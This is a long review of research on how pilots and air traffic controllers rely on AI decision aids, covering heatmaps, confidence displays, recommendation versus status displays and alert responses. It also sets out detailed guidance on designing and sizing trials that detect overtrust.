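Highlights could also draw attention away from unmarked areas. A controller who sees aircraft A and B highlighted might take longer to notice that F is climbing towards them. Puri and colleagues (2019) found that chess players could overlook important pieces that a heatmap had not marked. In a simulated quality-control task by Müller, Reindel and colleagues (2024), people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no explanation.

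The effect seems to depend on whether people have to search for something. Correct highlights have consistently helped people find targets, but misplaced highlights made little difference to people estimating ages, who already knew where to look. Alqaraawi and colleagues found that heatmaps made people notice the highlighted features, but could not tell whether people neglected other features as a result. Controllers search for conflicts among many aircraft, so misplaced highlights are a more serious concern for them than the results for simple photographs suggest.

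A third explanation is that maps for right and wrong answers often look almost identical, so they don't help people tell the two apart. Müller suggests this is why maps did not help people deal with wrong answers in several studies. Across three experiments, Colin and colleagues found that maps became less helpful as the features that distinguished two classes became more alike. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because the experiments also differed in the images and in what participants had to understand. The snow in the husky photographs is a counterexample, because the maps made the model's mistake visible.

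The effort of checking may matter too. Müller cites studies in which maps slowed people down or overloaded them, including professional AI developers. A busy operator might glance at a map, see that it looks sensible and accept the advice. This is plausible, but the baggage-screening experiment did not test it, because opening a bag took everyone the same 10 seconds. Participants seemed to consider whether checking was worthwhile. Those who could request explanations did so much more often during false alarms, when they would see a picture, than during misses, when they would get only a line of text. They also opened more bags during false alarms, so the delay did not stop them from checking when they had a specific reason for doubt.

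Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps people verify the answer. A heatmap over a suspected knife can do this, because the screener can look at the marked spot and see whether a knife is there. An attribution map for a conflict-resolution advisory helps a controller less with verification. It can highlight the two aircraft that influenced the advice, but the controller still has to work out whether a 15-degree turn will keep them apart.

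## Other displays that help operators judge a single piece of advice

Highlighting the parts of a text that influenced an AI's advice seems to help least with hard decisions. In *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, Zhang (2024) describes an online experiment in which 200 people used an AI's advice to guess professions from short biographies. The highlights reduced over-reliance on the AI for easy decisions, became less effective as decisions got harder, and tended to increase over-reliance for the hardest ones.

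A display can show how confident the aid is, what range of solutions exists, or which facts bear on the decision. The software can also hold back its advice until the operator has made a plan. Researchers have tested the first three options with pilots, but none of those experiments included a heatmap, so any comparison with heatmaps is indirect.

### Showing how confident the aid is

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tailplane can cause a stall, where the iced surface no longer produces enough lift. Pilots usually lower the nose to recover from a wing stall, but they do roughly the opposite for a tailplane stall and pull back on the controls. Following wrong advice can therefore make the problem worse.

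McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested an aid that used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle icing. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw continually updated information about its confidence. A presentation hosted by NDIA, a US defence industry association, calls this a "confidence trend display" because it showed both the aid's current confidence and how that confidence had changed.

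To measure calibration, the researchers compared pilots' estimates of the aid's accuracy with its actual accuracy. Pilots who saw updated confidence gave more precise estimates. They also had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

Of these three results, the estimates are the weakest evidence of how pilots judge single pieces of advice, because they cover only the aid's overall accuracy. The reversals are more informative, because a pilot who has followed wrong advice can still recover by noticing the mistake and doing the opposite. The drop in stalls could mean that pilots accepted more right advice, rejected more wrong advice, or both.

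An earlier icing experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, separated the effects of accurate and inaccurate advice. It divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a *status display*, which shows what the problem is, and one had a *command display*, which shows what to do about it. Pilots with either display handled the icing better than pilots without an aid when the information was accurate, but worse when it was inaccurate, especially if they had a command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar.

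Sarter and a co-author concluded that status displays may be preferable to command displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In air traffic control, "turn right 15 degrees" is a command, while "these aircraft will pass 3 miles apart" is a status. A controller can compare the status with the radar picture before choosing a solution.

### When the confidence is wrong

A confidence display helps only if the confidence it shows is accurate. Zhang notes that showing a model's uncertainty has repeatedly improved people's reliance on advice, but that this uncertainty is very hard to estimate accurately because models can be wrong with high confidence.

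Confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the advisories shown with 90% confidence turn out to be right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose that two aids each give 100 advisories, of which 78 are right, but only the first has calibrated confidence:

| Confidence shown | Advisories | Wrong, calibrated aid | Wrong, uncalibrated aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70 | 7 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 7 |
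| **Total** | **100** | **22** | **22** |

A controller with too little time to check everything might check only the 30 advisories with low confidence. With the calibrated aid, these include 15 of the 22 errors. With the other aid, they include 7, about as many as the controller would find by checking 30 advisories at random. That aid labels its remaining 15 errors as 90% confident, which encourages the controller to accept them.

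The confidence an aid displays must be calibrated, and it must also vary with the chance of an error. An aid that was right 78% of the time and showed 78% for every advisory would be perfectly calibrated, but its display would not help the controller decide which advisories to check.

An evaluator can test whether displayed confidence matches accuracy by grouping past advisories by the confidence shown and counting how many in each group were right. The highest confidence levels need the most data. Even 300 advisories in a row without an error would only just rule out an error rate above 1%. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test, and a model's displayed confidence can stay high when something the model does not take into account has changed.

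### Showing one route or the range of routes

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, compared a recommended route with a display of the possible routes. Eight helicopter pilots flew between waypoints in a simulator, avoiding areas of bad weather and trying to keep their routes short. They used three displays:

- The *baseline display* was a map of the helicopter, the waypoints and the weather.
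- The *advisory display* added the shortest safe route that needed no more than one turn between waypoints.
- The *constraint-based display* marked all the places where a single turn would give a safe route. Ellipses showed how many extra kilometres each turning point would add.

The constraint-based display resembles the solution-space diagram in MAHALO, since both leave the choice of solution to the operator.

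Each pilot flew two courses with each display, and the second leg of each course contained a situation that the software could not handle properly. On one course, the shortest route went through a gap between two weather areas and needed two turns. On the other, a new weather area appeared on the map, but the software did not account for it, so the advised route ran through the bad weather. The shortest safe route went around the other side.

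According to the paper's abstract, pilots chose the best route in 6 of these 16 situations with the advisory display and in 14 of 16 with each of the other two displays. Only 2 of 8 pilots used the gap with the advisory display, compared with all 8 with the baseline display and 7 with the constraint-based display. When new weather appeared, 4 of 8 pilots with the advisory display chose the shorter way around.

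The abstract's totals imply that 6 pilots with the baseline and 7 with the constraint-based display chose the shorter way around the new weather. Those counts cannot produce the test statistic that the paper reports for this situation, but 8 out of 8 with each display would produce it exactly, so the correct totals may be 16 and 15 instead of 14 and 14. Pilots did much worse with the advisory display in either case, although its effect was statistically clear only for the gap (p < 0.01). For the new weather, the p-value of 0.018 did not meet the paper's stricter threshold for multiple tests.

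No pilot followed the advice into bad weather. The four who went the longer way changed the advised route to make it safe but kept its general direction, much like a controller who corrects an unsafe 15-degree turn without reconsidering which aircraft to move. Keeping the advised direction can still have consequences. The researchers analysed the fuel estimates that seven pilots made when new weather appeared. With the advisory display, three of the seven wrongly thought they could reach the next waypoint, and all three had gone the longer way. One pilot made this mistake with the constraint-based display and none did with the baseline, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.097).

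The advisory display helped with some of the planning it was designed for. On the course without new weather, no pilot who used it overestimated how much of the course their fuel would cover. Pilots made this mistake four times with the baseline and five times with the constraint-based display.

### Why preference is a poor guide

The pilots still preferred the advisory display and, overall, rated their confidence highest when using it. Their confidence stayed high even when new weather made its advice obviously wrong. In the same situation, their confidence using the baseline display tended to fall, although its map was still correct.

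Friesen and colleagues could not tell whether pilots preferred the advisory display despite making worse decisions with it or because they had not noticed that their decisions were worse. The second explanation is likely when a pilot flies around both weather areas, because the pilot never sees how much shorter the other route would have been, and the extra distance therefore cannot affect the rating. Pilots' ratings of their own situation awareness have the same weakness, because people cannot report information they missed.

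Convenience also affects which displays pilots prefer. Helicopter pilots must fly by hand while planning the route, so they welcome a display that does the planning, even if they have to correct its advice. The researchers suggest that some pilots may also have rated how useful a display should be in principle rather than how much it helped them.

The plain advisory that the Toulouse experts preferred to the heatmap is also a command display, and their preference does not show that they would notice more bad advice with it.

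In the helicopter experiment, pilots made no better decisions with the constraint-based display than with the baseline, so the experiment does not show that displaying a range of solutions is better than a simple map. Some pilots said the constraint-based display was hard to learn or took too much work. A trajectory density map could have the same drawback because it also shows a range of safe paths. When the software missed the new weather, the constraint-based display marked unsafe turning points as safe, although its ellipses still gave the correct extra distances.

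### What airline pilots want from a diversion aid

An airliner diverts when it cannot or should not land at its planned destination, for instance because a passenger is seriously ill. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues (2023) showed eight pilots two mock-ups of an aid for choosing another airport. One ranked the nearby airports by criteria the pilot had set. The other pointed out possible problems at each airport throughout the flight but did not rank the airports.

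The pilots rejected the idea of working out, while making a decision, whether to trust the aid. Seven said they would use it only if they could rely on it. When the interviewers asked what they would do if the aid might be missing something important, one replied that an aid used in that way "occupies me more than making the decision myself".

The pilots did not want to trust the aid blindly, though. Six said they would double-check its output, and five said they would make their own decision before consulting it. Zhang and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction by saying that pilots are willing to compare the aid's output with their own thinking but do not want the extra job of reviewing the aid during an emergency. A heatmap of a model's inputs adds to the work of reviewing the aid.

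The work on the mock-ups also shows that early findings about preference can change. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a preliminary report on the project, reported that pilots seemed to prefer the unobtrusive hints. In the full results, five pilots preferred the ranking, two preferred the hints, and five said they would like a combination.

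### Recommendations or support before the decision

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, turned these ideas into a working aid and tested it in a flight simulator with 32 professional pilots. All versions displayed a map and a table of nearby airports, with details such as weather, runways and fuel. Eight pilots used each version:

- The *baseline* displayed the table only after an emergency began and gave no advice.
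- *Recommendations* ranked the airports in an emergency and marked up to three as the best options. Yellow and red highlights showed which criteria an airport barely met or failed.
- *Continuous support* displayed the table and highlights during normal flight too, but never recommended an airport.
- The *combined version* gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

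The most informative scenario was the closure of Hamburg airport. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, without considering that many other aircraft would also divert there. The researchers had told pilots that the aid ignored anything missing from the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about the traffic:

| Version | Over-reliant pilots | Over-reliant, or avoided Hanover for another reason |
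|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the baseline was statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). The gap between recommendations and continuous support was two pilots, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 30% of the time. The experiment is reasonable evidence that recommendations increased over-reliance, but weak evidence that continuous support is safer.

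The last column, calculated from the reasons pilots gave, weakens the main result somewhat. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover without mentioning traffic, for instance because Berlin was closer. If they hadn't thought about traffic, they avoided the aid's blind spot partly by luck. With them included, the count is 3 pilots in the baseline against 6 with recommendations, a difference that could easily be chance.

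Highlights influenced pilots even without a recommendation. The aid used red to mark slightly wet runways at Berlin and some other airports. Baseline pilots saw the same information without the colour and quickly dismissed it as unimportant. Many pilots who saw the highlights found the red hard to ignore, even though they also considered the runways safe. A heatmap could have the same effect on controllers, for whom red already signals urgency.

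Recommendations also saved less time than the researchers had expected:

| Scenario | Difference in average decision time |
|---|---|
| Engine failure | Recommendations 85 seconds faster than baseline (p = 0.066), continuous support 99 (p = 0.025), combined 119 (p = 0.006) |
| Passenger with a heart attack | Combined 82 seconds faster than recommendations alone (p = 0.073) |
| Airport closure | No significant differences |

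Zhang and colleagues suggest that pilots who had continuous support could prepare a plan in advance, which a recommendation then confirmed. Pilots who saw only a recommendation had to start checking it during the emergency. But the way time was measured somewhat favours continuous support, because the clock started when a pilot opened the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so any earlier planning with the table was not counted.

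The interviews afterwards suggest what such a display should include. Thirty of the 32 pilots said its main benefit was a quick overview of information they now collect from several places. Seventeen asked what the aid's calculations covered, such as whether the flight time included the approach to the runway, while only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A display for controllers might similarly note that the advised turn does not account for a storm or a military area. The Hanover result suggests that this note should appear with the advice, since a general warning before the flight did not stop pilots from overlooking the traffic.

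### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the software so that people have to think before they can follow its advice. In the most direct form, the operator enters a decision before the advice appears. Other forms make the operator wait for the advice. Zhang reports that these methods can reduce over-reliance but users dislike them.

Operators who decide before seeing the advice have something to compare it with. A captain in the diversion experiment likened this to letting the first officer speak first, because a junior colleague who has heard the captain's opinion may simply agree. Deciding first helps only if the operator can make a reasonable plan alone.

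The main drawback is time, because the operator makes the first plan without the aid's help. If a plan takes a controller 20 seconds, making one for each of 100 advisories takes about 33 minutes. In the earlier example, asking for a plan only for the 30 low-confidence advisories would reduce this to 10 minutes. The controller would then have a chance to catch 15 of the 22 errors if the aid's confidence were calibrated, but only 7 if it were not.

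Forcing a controller to wait or enter a plan would be dangerous when aircraft are about to lose separation. It is easier to justify in training, or for conflicts that the aid detects many minutes ahead.

### Comparing the displays

The speeds in this table are estimates based on how each display works, because the experiments did not measure how long operators took to check each one.

| Display | What the operator can check | How fast | Known failure |
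|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Whether the highlighted inputs seem relevant | Seconds | Can look right when the advice is wrong |
| Trajectory density map | Which paths the algorithm found safe | Slow on a busy screen | Clutters the radar picture |
| Recommendation alone | Whether it matches the operator's own plan | Seconds | Draws operators towards wrong advice |
| Updated confidence | Which advice needs a closer look | At a glance | Misleads if the confidence is inaccurate |
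| Status display | Whether the reported problem fits other information | Seconds | Makes performance worse if the status is wrong |
| Constraint-based display | Which other solutions are possible | Slow without practice | Leaves out hazards the software does not know about |
| Continuous support | Facts about each option | Mostly before the decision | Minor warnings can sway the choice |
| Deciding first | Whether the advice agrees with an independent plan | As long as planning takes | Too slow for urgent conflicts, and unpopular |

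## Planning a trial that can detect overtrust

A trial can detect overtrust only if some of the advice is wrong. Neither ARTIMATION nor MAHALO deliberately included wrong advice, but an experiment from medicine offers a useful model. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge 80 chest X-rays each, with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Each person saw 20 cases with the advice alone, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

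Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. Differences appeared when the researchers separated right advice from wrong and good explanations from poor ones, using radiologists' ratings of how much correct information each explanation contained. Heatmaps made people about 5 points less accurate than no explanation when a good map came with wrong advice or a poor map came with right advice. Some of the study's effects were no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

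### State the claim and the pass criteria

Kayser and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data. This matters because a trial like this produces many measures, and a researcher who chooses among them afterwards can nearly always find one that favours the heatmap. For a conflict-resolution aid, the plan might claim that the heatmap helps controllers accept more right advice without accepting more wrong advice. The heatmap would pass if:

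- acceptance of right advice rises by at least 5 percentage points, and
- the 95% confidence interval for the change in accepted wrong advice excludes a rise of 10 points or more.

Controllers and safety staff should choose these limits, since they can best judge how many extra errors a faster decision is worth. The plan should also state what counts as wrong advice, for example by using the ten-minute separation rule described earlier.

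*Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, a 2025 experiment, shows how mixing inefficient advice with wrong advice can mislead. Its simulated AI gave the best answer five times in eight, a second-rate answer twice and the worst answer once. Its accuracy was 75% if second-rate answers count as half right, but each person saw the worst answer only once per display.

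### Prepare the advice and the maps

The wrong advisories should be the model's own mistakes. If a researcher replaces a good turn with a bad one, the model never recommended the bad turn, so no real heatmap exists to explain it. To find real mistakes, the researcher can run the model on thousands of simulated conflicts, use the simulator to identify unsafe advisories, and select from those. Kayser and colleagues similarly had radiologists annotate 160 cases, then chose 80.

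The drawback of using a real model's mistakes is that they may come from unusual cases, as Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. The researcher should therefore match right and wrong advisories on traffic, conflict angle and time remaining, and compare the displays using the same wrong advisories.

The trial needs three displays, identical except for the map:

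- *Advice alone* provides the baseline.
- *Advice with the real map* shows the map that the software produced for that advisory.
- *Advice with a substitute map* uses the same colours and highlights about as many aircraft, but ignores the model.

The substitute is necessary because merely believing they have a clever aid may change how people behave. The 2023 paper *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* found that people with a fake AI performed better and responded faster, even after the researchers had told them to expect poor performance.

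To make the substitutes, the researcher asks a separate panel of controllers to name the important aircraft in each situation, then prepares a matching map that highlights those aircraft and a non-matching map that highlights others. The researcher assigns the two versions at random, keeping the share of matching maps the same as for the real maps. The substitutes are then about as plausible as the real maps, but a match doesn't indicate whether the advice is right.

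Other controllers should check the maps without knowing which are real. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, a study of chatbot advice on everyday dilemmas. They required people who did not know the intended answer to identify the recommendation and the reason behind it, each with at least 85% success. In a comparable test for heatmaps, controllers would say which aircraft a map highlights and how sensible the highlighting seems.

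### Cross right and wrong advice with matching and non-matching maps

Both right and wrong advice should appear with both matching and non-matching maps. Park and colleagues left out one of the four combinations in their study, advice that matched neither the person's decision nor their reasons. They therefore could not test whether matching reasons have the same effect when the decision does not match. With all four combinations and three displays, each comparison answers a different question:

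| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Real map and advice alone | The total effect of adding the map |
| Substitute map and advice alone | The effect of a plausible picture that contains no information from the model |
| Real map and substitute map, wrong advice | Whether the map's connection to the model helps controllers catch errors |
| Matching and non-matching substitutes, same wrong advisory | How far a match alone leads controllers to accept errors |
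| Matching and non-matching substitutes, same right advisory | How much good advice controllers reject because the map looks odd |

For the last two comparisons, half the controllers see the matching version of a given advisory and half see the non-matching version. Each advisory has only one real map, so a researcher cannot do this with real maps. Any difference between matching and non-matching real maps could therefore come from the traffic rather than from the maps.

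Researchers can also use the results to predict how different maps would perform. Suppose that controllers accept 40% of wrong advice without a map, 70% with a matching substitute and 30% with a non-matching one. If a real map matches in 60% of wrong cases, the predicted acceptance rate is 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%, which is worse than with no map. If it matches in only 10% of wrong cases, the predicted rate is 34%, which is better. If controllers do clearly better with the real map than predicted, they are probably learning something from it beyond whether it matches.

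### Decide whether to record the controller's own solution first

Measures such as RAIR and RSR require the controller to give a solution before seeing the advice. Guo and colleagues add that this step prevents people from relying entirely on the advice without considering their own answer. This is a problem for a trial meant to detect that behaviour.

One alternative is to record controllers' solutions weeks earlier, as Westin and colleagues did in MAHALO. This doesn't interrupt the trial, but controllers do not always solve the same conflict in the same way. For a trial of overtrust, the best compromise is to run the main comparison without asking controllers for a first solution, then ask for one in a separate block at the end.

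*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) describes a shortcut that an aviation trial should avoid. Participants saw advice only when it differed from their first answer, because none of ten students in a preliminary test had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. In air traffic control, this would remove the cases in which the controller and the aid make the same mistake. Controllers would also know that any advice they saw contradicted their plan.

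### Run the sessions

**Training.** Controllers need enough practice that the results reflect the displays rather than unfamiliarity with the software. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave people 20 minutes of instruction and 20 practice problems without the aid, then another 20 minutes of instruction on the aid. The amount of practice should be the same for each display, and it should include some wrong advice. The researcher should describe the aid's reliability to controllers in the words an operator would use in service.

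Even good training cannot replace experience. *Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 study of British controllers, found that they learn when to depend on a tool by using it daily and talking to colleagues. A trial of a few hours therefore measures early trust, which may change.

**Traffic and time pressure.** Each display should appear in both light and heavy traffic, because workload alone can raise acceptance. Such a trial is possible: Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) tested imperfect conflict-resolution advice with novices and professional controllers at different traffic loads. The time limit should be realistic and the same for every display. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, decisions took 36.0 seconds with advice alone and 39.6 seconds with a heatmap. Researchers should report timeouts separately instead of counting them as rejections.

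**Attention to the map.** *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had people select the features the AI had highlighted before they could make a final decision. This step ensures that people read the explanation, but it could make controllers study a map more closely than they would at work. It is better to wait until controllers have decided, and then ask them which features were highlighted on only a few of the advisories.

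Three displays can be shown in six orders, so 24 controllers would allow four per order. With 21, the researcher can assign seven to each of three orders, chosen so that each display comes first, second and third equally often. This controls for practice and fatigue, but not fully for the effect of one display on the next. For example, a controller who catches a serious error with the first display may distrust the other two. Kayser and colleagues tried to limit this effect by telling people that each display came from a different AI and requiring three-minute breaks. The researcher should also vary when the errors occur.

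Controllers should see each wrong advisory only once, because they may recognise it the second time. With nine wrong advisories and three displays, the researcher can split the advisories into three sets of three and vary which set goes with which display, so that a third of the controllers see each pairing. Repeating scenarios is safer for ordinary traffic or for recording controllers' solutions beforehand. Westin and colleagues made their sector roughly octagonal so that they could turn a scenario to a new angle and reuse it without controllers recognising it. They still used only two conflicts in the main experiment, because each controller was available for just three hours.

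Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, with an average of about 309 participants. Recruiting students can make it easier to reach a useful sample size, but they may respond differently from experienced controllers. The researcher should balance the displays within each group and report each group's results separately. Testing whether a heatmap affects the two groups differently takes about four times as many decisions as testing for an overall effect of the same size.

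After the final ratings, the researcher should debrief controllers by asking whether they noticed the errors, recognised any scenarios or suspected that some maps were not real. The researcher should then replay every wrong advisory and explain the substitute maps, so that nobody leaves with a false idea of what the aid can do. Controllers should know from the start that some advice may be wrong and that the researcher will withhold some details until the end. They should also agree not to discuss the errors with colleagues who haven't taken part yet.

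### Work out the sample size

Suppose that controllers accept 40% of wrong advice without a map, and the trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65% at the 5% significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average, the number of wrong-advice decisions needed with each display is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

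The required number here is (1.384 + 0.574)² / 0.0625, or about 62. With 21 controllers, each would need about three wrong advisories per display, or nine in all. If the plan specifies two main comparisons and divides the 5% significance level between them, the required number rises from 62 to 75.

Smaller effects require far more data. Detecting a rise from 40% to 55% takes about 170 decisions per display, and a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 390.

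This calculation treats every decision as independent, but some people accept more advice than others, so two decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each person uses only one display and makes m decisions about wrong advice, the researcher multiplies n by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so each display needs 87 decisions from 29 people. Adding more errors per person helps only up to a point. With 20 errors each, the factor is 4.8 and each display still needs 15 people.

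If everyone uses every display, a person who accepts a lot of advice raises the count for all of them, and much of the difference between people cancels out. The factor becomes

$$1 + (m-1)\rho_{\text{same}} - m\rho_{\text{different}}$$

where the two correlations are for decisions with the same display and with different displays. The table assumes three wrong advisories per person with each display used:

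| Design | ρ, same display | ρ, different displays | Factor | Decisions per display | People for three displays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 0.2 | none | 1.4 | 87 | 87 |
| Same people, habits fully carry over | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50 | 17 |
| Same people, habits partly carry over | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 69 | 23 |

Using the same people is therefore much more efficient, and 21 controllers are roughly enough to detect a rise of 25 points.

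Decisions about the same advisory are also correlated, because some errors are easier to spot than others. In Kayser and colleagues' statistical model, the variance was 0.059 between people and 0.295 between images. Dividing each by the total variance, which includes 3.29 for the chance variation in this type of model, gives correlations of 0.016 for decisions by the same person and 0.081 for decisions about the same image. The figure for people is probably too low for planning a trial of overtrust, because it combines accuracy on right and wrong advice. Accepting everything raises a person's accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong, so the effects partly cancel in the average.

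If each display had its own three errors and all 21 controllers saw them, the factor for shared advisories alone would be 1 + 20 × 0.081, or about 2.6, using the figure for images. Rotating the wrong advisories removes most of this problem, because every error then appears with every display. These formulas give a first estimate, so the researcher should then simulate the complete design using pilot data, as Kayser and colleagues did.

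A trial of this size can detect a large increase in accepted errors, but it cannot show that a map is safe. If controllers accepted 40% of wrong advice both with and without the map, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −17 to +17 points. The pass criteria require ruling out a rise of 10 points. To have an 80% chance of doing so, the trial would need about 380 decisions per display, which means showing each of 21 controllers 18 wrong advisories per display.

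### Choose how often the aid is wrong

A realistic error rate makes even the smaller trial difficult. If each advisory takes two minutes, giving each controller nine wrong ones requires:

| Advice that is right | Advisories per controller | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 1 hour |
| 80% | 45 | 1.5 hours |
| 90% | 90 | 3 hours |
| 95% | 180 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 900 | 30 hours |

Making the aid's errors more frequent saves time but can make people more careful. Matzen and colleagues asked 208 people to look for a T among similar shapes, with a simulated AI that drew a box around its answer. The AI's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. When there was no T and the AI boxed another shape, people with the least accurate AI almost always noticed the error, while people with the most accurate AI noticed it significantly less often. At 95% accuracy, each person saw only two errors of each type, so the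 most realistic condition produced the least data on how people respond to errors.

The effect may be modest. A follow-up tested 587 people with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%. They tended to catch fewer errors as accuracy rose, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Gegoff and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task about choosing uncrewed vehicles for missions. Among people who saw the more detailed explanation, those with a 65% reliable aid rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with a 90% reliable aid rejected 65%. The difference was significant in a one-sided test, but reliability had no significant effect across both levels of detail. The extra detail helped people accept correct advice but not reject wrong advice.

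The aid also cannot be too unreliable. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research suggesting that an aid may be worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70–75%. A trial below that level would test an aid that nobody should use. About 80% is a reasonable choice for the main trial because it gives each controller nine errors in 45 advisories. However, the result may underestimate how often controllers would accept a rare error in service.

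A second, smaller test can address this. Each controller receives a long run of correct advisories and then a single wrong one. This is more realistic, and the decisions about wrong advice are independent because each controller makes only one. But detecting a rise from 40% to 65% would take 62 people per display, and few projects could recruit that many working controllers.

Researchers can get more data from fewer participants by recording how they check the advice, because they can check every advisory. Gegoff and colleagues suggest tracking participants' eyes or hiding information until they ask for it. The MAHALO simulator included a tool for checking separation, so a similar trial could record how often controllers used it before accepting an advisory. If a heatmap makes controllers check less when the advice is right, they may also miss more errors. Checking is only indirect evidence,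 though, because a person can look at the right information and still overlook the mistake. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes this effect in people who use software to prescribe medicines.

### Checklist for reading a study

| Fault | How it shows in the paper |
|---|---|
| No wrong advice | The methods give no error rate, or say that every advisory solved the conflict |
| Too few serious errors | The paper gives the aid's accuracy but not the number of wrong advisories per person and display |
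| No baseline | Every group saw some kind of explanation |
| No substitute map | The authors credit the model's reasons for a benefit that any plausible picture might have produced |
| Unequal difficulty | Each display had its own advisories, with no rotation |
| Trust used as proof of safety | The abstract mentions appropriate trust, but the results contain only ratings |
| Right and wrong advice combined | The paper reports acceptance or accuracy only as an overall figure |
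| Decisions treated as people | A test on 21 controllers has more than 100 degrees of freedom, and the model has no term for the person |
| No difference read as safe | The authors write that over-reliance did not increase, without a confidence interval |
| Outcome chosen afterwards | The paper has many measures, one significant result and no registered plan |
| Order effects | Everyone used the displays in the same order, or the paper does not mention order |
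| Unrealistic vigilance | The aid was wrong very often, or the instructions told people to look for errors |
| Groups compared badly | The effect was significant for experts but not students, and the authors call this a difference without testing it |
| Biased exclusions | The researchers removed people because they accepted wrong advice |

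## Monitoring reliance in live operations and meeting regulators' requirements

The explanation displays for controllers that Fennedy and colleagues review, including the ARTIMATION heatmap, are design concepts and research prototypes, so they cannot show how controllers would rely on a heatmap over months of real traffic. The closest field evidence comes from conflict alerts on controllers' screens and collision-avoidance systems in cockpits, two older aids without heatmaps. Records of both show how often controllers and pilots act on a warning, but reveal much less about whether they trust it.

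### How controllers respond to conflict alerts

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may be about to lose separation. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five facilities for a "cry-wolf" effect, in which frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them late. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

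This is encouraging because it suggests that controllers can tolerate many false alerts and still act on the true ones. But the comparison covered only five facilities, which may also have differed in traffic and staffing. An alert is also easier to check against the radar picture than advice on how far to turn.

Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) also used voice recordings in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a report for the FAA. They had recordings for 607 conflict alerts, 231 en route and 376 in the busier airspace around airports. Controllers did not respond to 62% of the en-route alerts and 44% of the others, yet none of these cases led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller's failure to keep aircraft properly separated.

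When controllers did not respond to an alert, there was often a good explanation. About half of the aircraft in the en-route alerts had a special status, for example as military aircraft in reserved airspace or training flights with manoeuvres agreed beforehand. In other cases, the controller may have judged that the aircraft would pass safely, or may not have noticed the alert. In 67% of the cases where controllers did respond, they had acted before the alert.

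Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that 81–87% of conflict alerts were unnecessary, while Wickens and colleagues classified 47% as false. Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. For example, if a controller has already turned an aircraft but the radar has not yet registered the turn, the alert is valid under the software's rules but gives the controller no new information. Allendoerfer and colleagues count it as a nuisance.

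The two studies also defined a response differently. Wickens and colleagues looked for a change in an aircraft's path, while Allendoerfer and colleagues listened for relevant radio calls. Of the 394 aircraft that received a response in the recordings, 357 received a traffic advisory or alert, which warns the pilot about the other aircraft, but only 125 received an instruction such as a turn or climb. Flight-path logs alone would not have shown many of these responses.

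Some systems produce too few true alerts to measure reliance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. At that rate, collecting 20 true alerts would take more than nine years.

### How pilots respond to collision-avoidance commands

When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) issues a resolution advisory, which is a command to climb, descend or level off. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Resolution advisories* (2025), pilots must obey these commands immediately, even if a controller has told them to do something else.

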